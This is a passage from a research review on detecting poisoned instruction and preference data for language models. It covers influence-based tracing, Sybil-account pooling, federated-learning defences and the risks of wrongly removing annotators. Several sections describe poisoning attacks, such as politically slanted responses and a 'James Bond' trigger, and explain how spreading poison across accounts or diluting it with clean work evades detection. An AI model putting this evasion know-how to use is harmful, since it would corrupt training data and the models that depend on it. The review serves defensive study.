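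Their method, f-INE, asks whether an example's effect stands out from this normal variation. At many points during training, it compares the gradient of a test question with the gradients of a random batch of training data, once with the suspect example in the batch and once without it. This produces two sets of similarity values. If a cut-off between the sets misclassifies a share α of one and a share β of the other, the influence is

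μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the sets overlap completely, μ is 0. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2. The method tries many cut-offs and keeps the value of μ furthest from zero.

Panda and colleagues added 50 poisoned pairs to LIMA, a public dataset of about 1,000 instruction–response pairs, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The poisoned responses answered ordinary requests about Joe Biden but included some criticism of him. More than 60% of the poisoned pairs ranked in the top 20% by f-INE score, compared with 44% for LESS.

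The top 20% contains about 210 pairs, so roughly 180 would be clean. Deleting all 210 would still leave up to 20 poisoned pairs, which may be enough to keep the attack working.

One poisoned response was a story about Biden's childhood that only hinted at criticism. LESS gave it a score of 0.04, because the average similarity was about the same with and without it. Its f-INE score was 2.64, which put it in the top 10%, because the similarity values with and without it had different extremes. Scores from f-INE also varied less across three training runs. The advantage of f-INE may depend on the task, since it beat TraceIn, an older method on which LESS is based, by only 0.05% in a test with mislabelled images of digits.

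### Reversing the meaning of the test questions

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2026) claims to find poisoned examples without prior knowledge of the attack. The main experiments use Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack on T5-small, a very small language model. Li calculates each training example's influence on a set of test texts, then reverses the meaning of the texts, for example by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the start, and calculates the influence again.

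An ordinary example should help with the original texts and hurt with the reversed ones, or the other way round. The influence of a poisoned example should stay strong and keep the same sign, because it depends on the name and not on the rest of the text.

With one such transformation, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Li's main comparison uses 1,000 examples, 3.3% of which are poisoned, so picking 653 of them at random would catch about 22 poisoned ones. If the flags instead came from Li's full pool of 50,000 examples, where 2% were poisoned, the method did slightly better than chance but missed 977 of the 1,000 poisoned examples.

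This test also used prior knowledge, because Li chose the 100 test texts with the most poison keywords. A developer who did not know about James Bond could not have chosen them.

Li then combined six transformations from three categories. The variance method flags examples whose influence changes most across transformations. This is hard to reconcile with the original reasoning that the influence of poisoned examples would stay the same. The voting method flags examples that look suspicious in several categories. The table shows what the reported precision and recall imply for 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned.

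| Method | Recall | Precision | Correct flags | False flags | Implied accuracy | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100% | 66% | 33 | 17 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Voting | 91% | 100% | 30 | 0 | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Combined | 100% | 33% | 33 | 67 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The figures for voting cannot all be right. With 30 correct flags and no false ones, voting would make three errors in 1,000, but an accuracy of 95.0% means 50 errors. If the accuracy and recall are right, there were 47 false flags and the precision was only 39%. The combined method's 67 false flags raise the same doubt. If it flags everything that either variance or voting flags, and voting has no false flags, it can have at most the 17 from variance. Until someone repeats the experiment, the claim of perfect precision deserves little weight.

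Results on other models are mixed. Li poisoned 1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with the answer "James Bond always wins" and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples and 15 of the top 100 were poisoned, far more than expected by chance. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model no longer produced the sentence. This is surprising because GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so around 60 poisoned ones should have remained. A search for repeated answers would have found all the poisoned problems.

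Li applied a simple threshold to data that was 5% poisoned, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Recall was 100% but precision was 5.9%, so the method must have flagged about 85% of the dataset.

### Knowing the behaviour in advance

All of these tracing methods need examples that show the behaviour. In the Biden experiment, Panda and colleagues used ten test questions about Biden, with the negative statement marked as correct. Min and colleagues got their best results with validation sets aimed at the particular bias. When the validation examples came from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.62. About 50 validation examples were enough to detect the bias.

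A successful audit could supply those examples. If it revealed that a model mentions Guatemala in its poems, the developer could use such poems as the validation set. But none of these studies ran both steps in sequence, and if an audit misses an attack, the developer has no examples to trace.

A developer could also test a list of behaviours that an attacker might want. With the method of Min and colleagues, most of the computing time is spent before the first test. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 examples took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. At those speeds, testing 100 behaviours with 50 validation examples each would take about three more hours. But every test would wrongly flag some clean examples, and the list would have to include the attacker's real aim.

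The other methods differ in how much time they take and which saved models they need. Generating the fine-tuned model's responses on three tasks for the audit in *Localize-and-Detect* takes about seven minutes on one high-end GPU. Li needed up to four hours to score 1,000 examples on T5-small with six transformations, and at that rate 100,000 examples would take more than two weeks. f-INE uses gradients from 100 saved versions of the model and from a second model trained for comparison, so a developer who kept only the finished model would have to train it again.

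## Sybil accounts and evidence pooled by contributor

A detector that is too weak to judge a single pair may still identify an account that submits many poisoned ones. Suppose the detector gives each pair a score, measured in standard deviations, and poisoned pairs average 0.3 higher than clean ones. A single score is weak evidence, because about 38% of clean pairs score above the average poisoned one. But the average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n, so if an account submits 100 poisoned pairs, its average should be 3 standard errors above the clean average. If the attacker splits those pairs evenly over ten accounts, each account's average should be only 0.95 standard errors above the clean average.

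### Scoring accounts instead of pairs

A saboteur may also submit good work. If an account poisons a share f of its n pairs, its expected average, in standard errors, is

z = f × 0.3 × √n.

| Pairs from the account | Poisoned pairs | Share poisoned | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.0 |

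Submitting clean work therefore dilutes the evidence as much as using extra accounts does. An account that poisons 2% of its pairs would have to submit 250,000 pairs to reach a z of 3. By then it would have supplied 5,000 poisoned pairs, far more than attacks on instruction data have needed.

The developer must also correct for testing many accounts. Among 1,000 honest accounts, one or two will exceed a z of 3 by chance. To keep the chance of flagging any honest account at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of accounts, which raises the cut-off to 3.89. An account with 100 poisoned pairs would then have only a 19% chance of being caught. With about 300 poisoned pairs, the chance would be 90%. A developer who plans to read the flagged work before acting can keep the lower cut-off and accept a few false alarms.

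These figures hold only if honest contributors all have the same expected score, which is unlikely. Someone who writes only about medicine may score high on every pair because the vocabulary is unusual. If honest contributors' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the account with 100 poisoned pairs is only 1.3 standard deviations above a typical honest one, and adding more pairs could not raise that above 1.5. Comparing contributors only with others on the same project should remove some of this variation.

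Pooling flags by contributor could still make a mediocre filter much more effective. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, the best filter caught 38.8% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean ones. If its errors were independent, an account with 20 poisoned pairs would get at least three flags more than 99% of the time, while an honest account with 20 pairs would do so about 0.2% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because one person's pairs resemble each other, so honest people with unusual styles would reach three flags more often than that.

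### Why one person can appear as many

Pooling works only if the developer knows which pairs came from the same person. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that this is practically impossible without a trusted authority. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work with strangers. To check whether two strangers are distinct, a computer in such a network can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on what other computers tell it.

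A direct test of whether accounts belong to different people has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can therefore pass as at least ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each identity in turn and pass as any number of participants. Vouching also fails, because if three accepted members are enough to admit a newcomer, three dishonest members can admit any number of invented ones.

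Both problems also occur in annotation. One person can pass an hour-long entrance test 40 times in a working week, unless all applicants must take it at the same time. A referral scheme has the same weakness as vouching.

An annotation company therefore has to rely on an authority, such as a government that issues passports or a bank that checks its customers. Sometimes the dependence is less obvious, as in Douceur's example of a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so relied on whoever allocated them. A change in how addresses are allocated could unintentionally weaken such a system.

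According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks. But Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, ensuring this takes a manual or in-person process, which may be costly at scale. The certifying authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

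### Signals that link accounts

Without a perfect identity check, a company can look for signs that several accounts have the same owner. Each sign also has innocent explanations.

| Signal | What suggests a common owner | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The same document, face or bank account | Relatives who share a bank account |
| Device and network | The same computer or internet address | A shared home, office, campus or mobile network |
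| Timing | Accounts that are never active together, or always start together | Different time zones, or a shift at one firm |
| Writing style | The same habits and mistakes | The same guidelines, template or chatbot |
| Answers | The same unusual answers | Shared training or tastes |

False matches are a serious problem because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, but ten Sybil accounts with one owner make only 45 of them. Suppose a shared internet address is 50 times as common among Sybil pairs as among other pairs, and a close match in style is 20 times as common. If the two signals were independent, they would multiply the odds of a common owner by 1,000, but only to about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8%. They may not be independent, since people who live together may also write alike.

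Timing has the same problem. If two honest people each work one random four-hour stretch a day, the chance that they never overlap in 20 days is 0.03%, so about 150 of the 499,500 pairs would never overlap. A shared identity document is much stronger evidence, because it should be very rare among unrelated people.

All these signals can also miss Sybil accounts. If an attacker hires several people to work the accounts, the faces, devices, hours and writing styles may differ between accounts.

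### Testing clusters of accounts with gold questions

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, developed a method that groups accounts by their answers, then uses gold questions to test the groups. The method, SADU, applies to questions with a fixed list of options and one correct answer. It works as follows:

1. **Measure similarity.** If two workers share c questions and agree on a share a of them, their similarity is (2a − 1) × (2 / (1 + 1.3^(−c)) − 1). The first factor runs from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement. The second discounts thin evidence and is 0.13 for one shared question and 0.86 for ten.
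2. **Merge groups.** Each worker starts as a separate group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity. It stops when that similarity is no more than 0.1 above what it would expect between Sybil accounts and honest workers.
3. **Test the groups.** The developer mixes in ten gold questions. A group passes a question if more of its answers are right than wrong. Groups that pass fewer than 70% of the questions they answered count as Sybil groups.
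4. **Classify newcomers.** After five answers, a new worker joins the group whose answers match theirs most often.

Ten gold questions can serve the whole crowd, which is an advantage over testing people one by one. The agreement-matrix methods described earlier also cluster annotators, but they need a trusted annotator or an honest majority to identify the honest cluster.

In simulations, Yuan and colleagues gave each of 200 questions to five workers from a crowd of 100. Sixty of the workers were Sybil accounts that agreed with each other 90% of the time. With four options per question and honest workers who were right 70% of the time, SADU caught every Sybil account with a precision of 91%. With two options and honest workers who were right 85% of the time, recall was 83% and precision 84%, so it flagged roughly a quarter of the honest workers. Removing the flagged accounts still raised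 the accuracy of the final labels from 51% to 85%.

Sybil accounts are harder to detect when questions have two options, because an honest worker and a Sybil account will agree on half of the questions by chance. Preference labels usually have two or three options, so they are probably closer to this harder case.

The researchers also found one real attack, on a platform called ChinaCrowds. Twelve worker accounts answered 300 two-option questions, and one person controlled seven of the accounts. Ten accounts had submitted answers when SADU first ran. It flagged all six Sybil accounts then present, but also one of the four honest workers. It later classified the two newcomers correctly after six questions each. The first six Sybil accounts shared a bank account, so a search of the payment records would have found them without clustering.

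On real datasets with planted accounts, SADU's precision and recall were both lower when Sybils made up 10% of the crowd than at higher shares, because so few accounts were hard to group. In the simulations, recall stayed high at small shares but precision was lower, because many Sybil accounts never answered the same question. Poisoning a language model may take even fewer accounts. Yuan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the detector, and suggest that catching them would require other evidence, such as user profiles. Like other gold-question tests, SADU can miss a saboteur who lies about only one topic, and it can't compare instruction–response pairs.

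### Evidence from federated learning

No published study appears to have tested pooling detector scores by contributor on instruction–response pairs. Reliability scores for preference labels combine all of an annotator's answers, but Zhang and colleagues tested them against guessing and copying, not against poison spread over several accounts. Some public datasets also do not identify contributors, which limits such research.

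The closest measurements come from federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the change in the model's parameters, called an update, to a coordinator, which averages the updates. Each update summarises many records from one organisation, so the evidence is already pooled by contributor.

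Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybil participants joined in round 10 of 50. The study compared several defences:

- **FoolsGold** adds up each participant's updates over time and measures how closely the totals point in the same direction. Participants who are too similar to someone else get less weight.
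- **The median** replaces the average of the updates with the middle value for each parameter.
- **The identity gate** accepts updates only from hospitals that hold a credential from a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board.

The table gives the final model's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Sybil participants | Share of participants | FoolsGold | Median | Identity gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
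| Send identical random updates | 50% | 0.888 | 0.500 | 0.873 |
| Send varied random updates | 33% | 0.464 | No loss | 0.873 |
| Train on flipped labels | 50% | 0.892 | 0.186 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.888 even when identical Sybils made up 60% of participants, but it failed when varied Sybils made up 33%. FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants that are similar to each other, and the honest hospitals had become more similar than the Sybils were, so it reduced the hospitals' weight instead. By round 26, the Sybils had all the weight. FoolsGold still worked against Sybils that varied less.

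FoolsGold's success against flipped labels is more relevant here, because those attackers trained on poisoned data instead of sending random numbers. Their shared aim made their updates similar, and FoolsGold never gave them more than 4% of the weight. Several accounts that teach a language model the same behaviour might also produce similar gradients, even if their texts look different.

This may not carry over to crowdsourced data. The ten hospitals all did the same task, whereas crowd contributors may work on different ones. Honest contributors who follow the same template or use the same chatbot could look more alike than the attacker's accounts do. FoolsGold would then give the honest contributors' useful data less weight.

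The identity gate rejected all 15,785 of the Sybils' attempts to register an update during training, regardless of what they sent. As Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, this follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. The attack becomes possible again if the issuer gives credentials to fictitious hospitals.

The gate did not protect against a hospital with a genuine credential. When the largest hospital trained on flipped labels, the average AUC over three runs fell to 0.746. Most of the loss came from one run, which ended at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did so, the average was 0.411. Taking the median of the accepted updates kept AUC at about 0.89 in both cases, because the attackers were a minority of the ten hospitals. The study therefore recommends combining an identity check with robust averaging.

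A saboteur who registers once under a real name passes the identity check, as does the hospital with a genuine credential. The check limits how many accounts that person can open, but the developer still has to examine the work. Hospitals are easier to check than annotators because public authorities already license them.

### Bought and rented accounts

An identity check at registration doesn't show who uses the account later. According to AlgorithmWatch, some owners of accounts based in the United States or Europe hire a person in another country, usually in the Global South, to do the work, and the two split the pay. AlgorithmWatch followed a link in a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts". The name refers to Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, but AlgorithmWatch found no sign of an official connection.

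The trade seems to extend beyond a few sellers. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider contacted it. The main AI-training companies ban account reselling and say they have safeguards against it, but sellers were still offering "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

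Identity checks are a weaker defence against Sybil accounts when an attacker can buy accounts that real people opened with valid documents. Each extra identity then costs the price of an account, which may be much less than the cost of forging a passport.

A rented account is weak evidence of poisoning, because most people who rent accounts probably want the wages. The reporting describes fraud over access to paid work and does not mention sabotage. A company may still have good reason to close a rented account.

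Pooling can also hide poisoning when an account changes hands. If an honest owner submits 900 clean pairs and a buyer then adds 100 poisoned ones, z is 0.95 over the whole history but 3 over the last 100 pairs. The developer should therefore also test recent work separately, especially after a change in device, location or style. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the correction for multiple testing has to cover these tests too.

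### False matches and privacy

Shared networks can make honest colleagues look like a Sybil group. The annotation firm used in *Safe RLHF* kept 70 workers, who received the same training and may well have shared an office network, so their accounts could match on IP address, working hours and answers. Contributors who share a home, a university network or a computer in an internet café face the same risk.

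A wrong link can also hide an attacker. If a developer merges ten Sybil accounts, each with ten poisoned pairs, their combined z returns to 3. But if the developer also merges 90 honest accounts of the same size from the same network, z falls to 0.95. Scoring accounts both separately and in linked groups is therefore safer, as is treating a link as a reason to read the work, not as proof of fraud.

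Collecting the evidence burdens every contributor, including the honest ones. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four countries under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, over tracking and biometric checks on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Popular AI (2026) reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

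Stored identity data can also leak. Mercor suffered a breach that appears to include identity documents and recordings of users' faces and voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor linked the breach to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that many other firms use. An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed this.

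At least seven class actions against Mercor followed within two weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. One alleges that the company collected biometric information, monitored workers' computers, and passed the data to its partners. Mercor called the claims speculative and promised to refute them in court.

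Such a breach could also weaken identity checks at other companies. The head of Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, wrote on LinkedIn that the Mercor data would help criminals impersonate people. A deepfake made from a stolen face and voice might pass a remote check, and the victim can't replace their face as they could a stolen credential.

A developer can pool scores by contributor without names or faces. The labelling company could keep the identity records and attach a stable code to each contributor's pairs, with a second code for accounts it believes are linked. The developer could then test individual accounts and linked groups. But the labelling company would still hold the sensitive records, and the developer would have to trust the company's judgement about which accounts belong together.

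## Honest annotators who are removed by mistake

An honest contributor can lose their work because of a false match between accounts or an unusual opinion. Many detection methods score annotators by how often they agree with others, so a low score may mean carelessness, sabotage or a minority view.

### How a careful annotator gets a low score

Suppose 20% of a large crowd belongs to a minority with its own view of what is harmful. The minority and the majority hold opposite views on 30% of yes-or-no items and the same view on the rest, and each annotator reports their group's view correctly 90% of the time. Members of the majority will agree with a randomly chosen annotator on 78% of items, and members of the minority on 67%. A majority member who flipped a coin on 41% of the items would also score 67%. A filter based only on average agreement can't distinguish that person from a careful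 member of the minority.

Judgements of harm and politeness differ between groups, including political groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites research that links disagreement about offensiveness, politeness and toxicity to annotators' gender, race, age and region. It also cites work which found that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language that only members of the targeted group may recognise. If a developer removed those annotators for disagreeing with everyone else, the reward model could learn that the coded insults are harmless.

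Demographic traits, however, explain only a small part of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Recruiting a balanced crowd would therefore protect only some minority views, because many of these views aren't concentrated in any recognisable group.

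### Filters tested on known spammers

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common filters on two datasets in which other researchers had already identified the spammers. In DICES-350, 123 annotators judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were spammers. The other dataset is a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). It has 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 of the 207 respondents were spammers. Everyone answered every question in both datasets.

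Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each of four scores and removed the lowest-scoring ones. One score was MACE's estimate of competence. Another was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged over all of an annotator's partners. In its basic form, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which two annotators agree and e is the share expected by chance. A random score served as the baseline.

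The remaining score came from CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures designed for ambiguous tasks. Leaving out the terms that normalise it, annotator i's score is

Q(i) = [Σ_u s(i, u) × c(u)] × [Σ_j,u s(i, j, u) × c(u) × Q(j)].

Here s(i, u) is the similarity between the annotator's answer to item u and everyone else's combined answers, s(i, j, u) is the similarity to annotator j's answer, and c(u) is higher for items on which people agree. Because the scores depend on each other, the software recalculates them until they stabilize. If eight of ten other people answer "safe" and two answer "unsafe", s(i, u) is 0.97 for someone who says "safe" and 0.24 for someone who says "unsafe". Disagreeing lowers an annotator's score less on items that divide the crowd evenly. This gives a small minority little protection, because it usually faces a large majority on the items it disputes.

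The main measure was the share of annotators that each filter classified correctly. Removing a spammer raises this share and removing an honest annotator lowers it, so a filter does better than no filter only if more than half of the annotators it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter achieved this at any threshold, so removing the 40 lowest scorers would have removed at least 20 honest annotators.

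On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa did better than no filter as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth quickly did worse. The best results came from removing 2% to 4% of annotators, or at most five of the 123, which left most of the 19 spammers in the data.

Filtering also changed the items' average labels. Fleisig and colleagues measured the error in each item's average after filtering by comparing it with the average among known non-spammers. On the survey, the three filters had little effect on this error until they had removed about 5% of annotators, after which it grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased the error much faster than the other methods. It also reduced the variety of answers the most on both datasets. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on labels alone should remove fewer than 5% of annotators.

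The filters missed most spammers because their labels looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. This matters because, in simulations, all three filters found spammers who answered at random, but Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth missed those who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers seemed to be right.

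The finding about fixed answers may be partly circular, because *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that raters were removed for reasons that included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. In the survey, where Huang, Fleisig and Klein identified spam from people's written answers, the fixed pattern was less clear.

The evidence is also narrow. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only these two had several answers per item and still included the labels of enough known spammers. Others no longer included the spammers' labels or had no identified spammers. Neither of the two contains known saboteurs or comparisons between two responses, so the 5% limit is a reason for caution rather than a rule for every project.

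### Whose judgements survive the filter

A developer could instead remove people who contradict themselves, which seems fairer because someone can hold a minority view consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues studied such inconsistency in the *PluriHarms* ratings and in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *PluriHarms*, when the same person rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

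To compare annotators, they grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. An annotator's inconsistency on a theme is

variance of their ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of their ratings chosen at random.

A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They did this for the whole crowd, the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

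The paper reports that filtering changed 18.6% of verdicts, but its appendix suggests a lower figure. Using only the consistent half of the annotators, instead of the whole crowd, changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to add these two comparisons together. Even at 11.3%, the choice of annotators changed about one verdict in nine.

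Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers who keep all the ratings treat noise as signal. The consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the inconsistent half. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators does not single out one demographic group.

The opposite worry is that the filter changes whose views count, because it removes half of the crowd and the people it removes are more tolerant on average. A model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests, and we can't tell from the ratings whether that would be an improvement. Li, Mire and colleagues, who collected the ratings, treat the disagreement among raters as information about people's values.

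The inconsistency ratio may also penalise careful judgement. The dataset contains prompts of deliberately varied severity on each theme. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 has a ratio of 0, while someone who separates mild questions from dangerous requests has a higher one. Strict raters who ignore such differences could therefore explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

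### Separating mistakes from opinions

One way to separate an error from an opinion is to ask the person who gave the label. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four trained annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it for that pair now rejected their own explanation.

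Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted labels as errors when annotators no longer stood by them. By this test, 129 of 878 labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement was not error.

They also tested whether other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 were errors.

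| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 15 |
| Best method based on how a model learns the labels | 24 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, given the explanations | 46 |
| Least approval from the other three annotators | 47 |

Low support among crowd workers was a poor sign that a label was wrong. At least one of the four annotators still defended 65 of the 100 labels with the least support. Reading the explanations helped, but even the best method was wrong slightly more often than right.

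The procedure is slow, taking about 41 hours per annotator, or 20 minutes per item. It has been useful for one task so far, the only one Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried. It also relies on honesty, since a saboteur can defend a false label in the second round. A developer could still use it on a small scale by asking only flagged annotators to explain a few disputed labels. An honest annotator could then show that an unusual label was deliberate, while a saboteur would have to invent plausible reasons.

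NUTMEG, a method by Ivey and colleagues, works much like MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, and it needs no explanations. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its competence scores correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE and the other standard methods recovered the minority's labels less accurately, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate.

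NUTMEG requires each annotator's group, which many people misreport. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 52% of respondents said they answer questions about age untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could infer the groups from behaviour instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by agreement and reports that, across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this works better than modelling each annotator separately. But colluding annotators also form a cluster, and a method that estimates separate true labels for each cluster would preserve their poisoned labels as a legitimate perspective.

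### What removal costs a worker

On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose answers are rejected gets no pay for them. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters use to decide who may take their tasks. If a requester requires a 99% rate, someone with 100 completed tasks can have only one rejection and still qualify, while someone with 10,000 can have 100. A filter that wrongly rejects a new worker's answers can therefore shut them out of unrelated jobs.

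Respondents to the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein complained especially about automatic rejections without an explanation, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. The survey relied on workers' own accounts and covered only people in the United States who took the task soon after it appeared. Rejections can also hurt the requester, since 40.1% of respondents said a requester's approval rate affects how much effort they make.

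Fleisig and colleagues suggest combining label patterns with other evidence, such as working time, past acceptance rates and gold questions, but they did not test any combination. If workers are removed only when two independent signals both flag them, and each signal flags 5% of honest workers, only one in 400 honest workers will be removed. This rule also lowers recall, because if each signal catches 60% of spammers, both will catch only 36%.

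The signals used to remove annotators also have to be reliable. Past acceptance rates carry forward earlier mistakes, and working time is easy to fake. When a task set a minimum time, 41.5% of respondents said they spent the extra minutes on something else. Huang, Fleisig and Klein advise against rejecting work for speed unless no human could have done it that fast. They found written answers more useful for spotting spam, although language models may make those answers less reliable.

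### Down-weighting, review and appeal

Reducing the weight of a suspect annotator's labels is milder than removing the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each example's training loss by a weight that rises with the annotator's consistency. If a developer halved the weight of a 20% minority, its share of the total would fall to 11% instead of zero, and its members could keep working. But a saboteur would keep some influence too. Halving the weight of 100 poisoned pairs may be similar to leaving 50 at full weight, and the Llama results of Souly and colleagues suggest that 50 would work almost as well as 100.

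A person should decide whether to remove a suspected saboteur. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing flagged annotators' work before excluding anyone. During the review, the developer can set the doubtful labels aside and still pay the annotator, which protects both the model and the worker. Huang, Fleisig and Klein recommend explaining every rejection and using paid qualification tasks, so that fewer people fail during the main job. None of these studies measured how many wrong decisions a review or an appeal would reverse.

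Some of this is becoming a legal duty in Europe. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and it protects people hired through intermediaries in the same way. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* advises businesses to give written reasons for such decisions and to name a person who can explain them. The directive applies only to companies that meet its definition of a digital labour platform, so it may not cover every annotation firm.

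Telling workers why they were removed can also help attackers, because a worker who learns which gold question they failed can warn others. A developer can limit the damage by retiring a gold question after it comes up in an appeal.

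## Limits of detection, and guarantees that do without it

A review can show that an annotator's labels are wrong or would make the model worse, but it usually can't show why the annotator submitted them.

### Harm without a motive

Suppose one contributor in 1,000 wants to make a model ramble, 20 in 1,000 sincerely like long answers, and both kinds submit the same labels. If nobody else submits such labels, a contributor who does has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being a saboteur. Collecting more labels from that person doesn't change this probability, because a saboteur and a sincere contributor are equally likely to submit each new label.

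With enough labels, a developer can tell that an annotator is wrong too often, even on a chosen 2% of items, but not whether the annotator lied or misunderstood the topic.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the data, for example from messages between accounts, payments from a sponsor or a confession. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst response is known only because they told Cox. A developer can still drop data because of its effect on the model, without deciding whether the annotator was dishonest.

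### Pairs that are harmless one at a time

Poisoned pairs can also be correct and harmless individually and do damage only as a set. For example, a contributor might answer 100 requests for advice on which of two equally good products to buy, and recommend the same one 70 times. No single answer is wrong, but an even-handed contributor would recommend each product about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations too high.

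A developer who was already counting that product would notice. But a developer who searched for 10,000 possible names and themes would need a cut-off of about 4.5 standard deviations to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, and the contributor would fall below that cut-off.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend adding white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, and audits of the trained model, though their audits only sometimes detected the attack.

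### Backdoors and ordinary features

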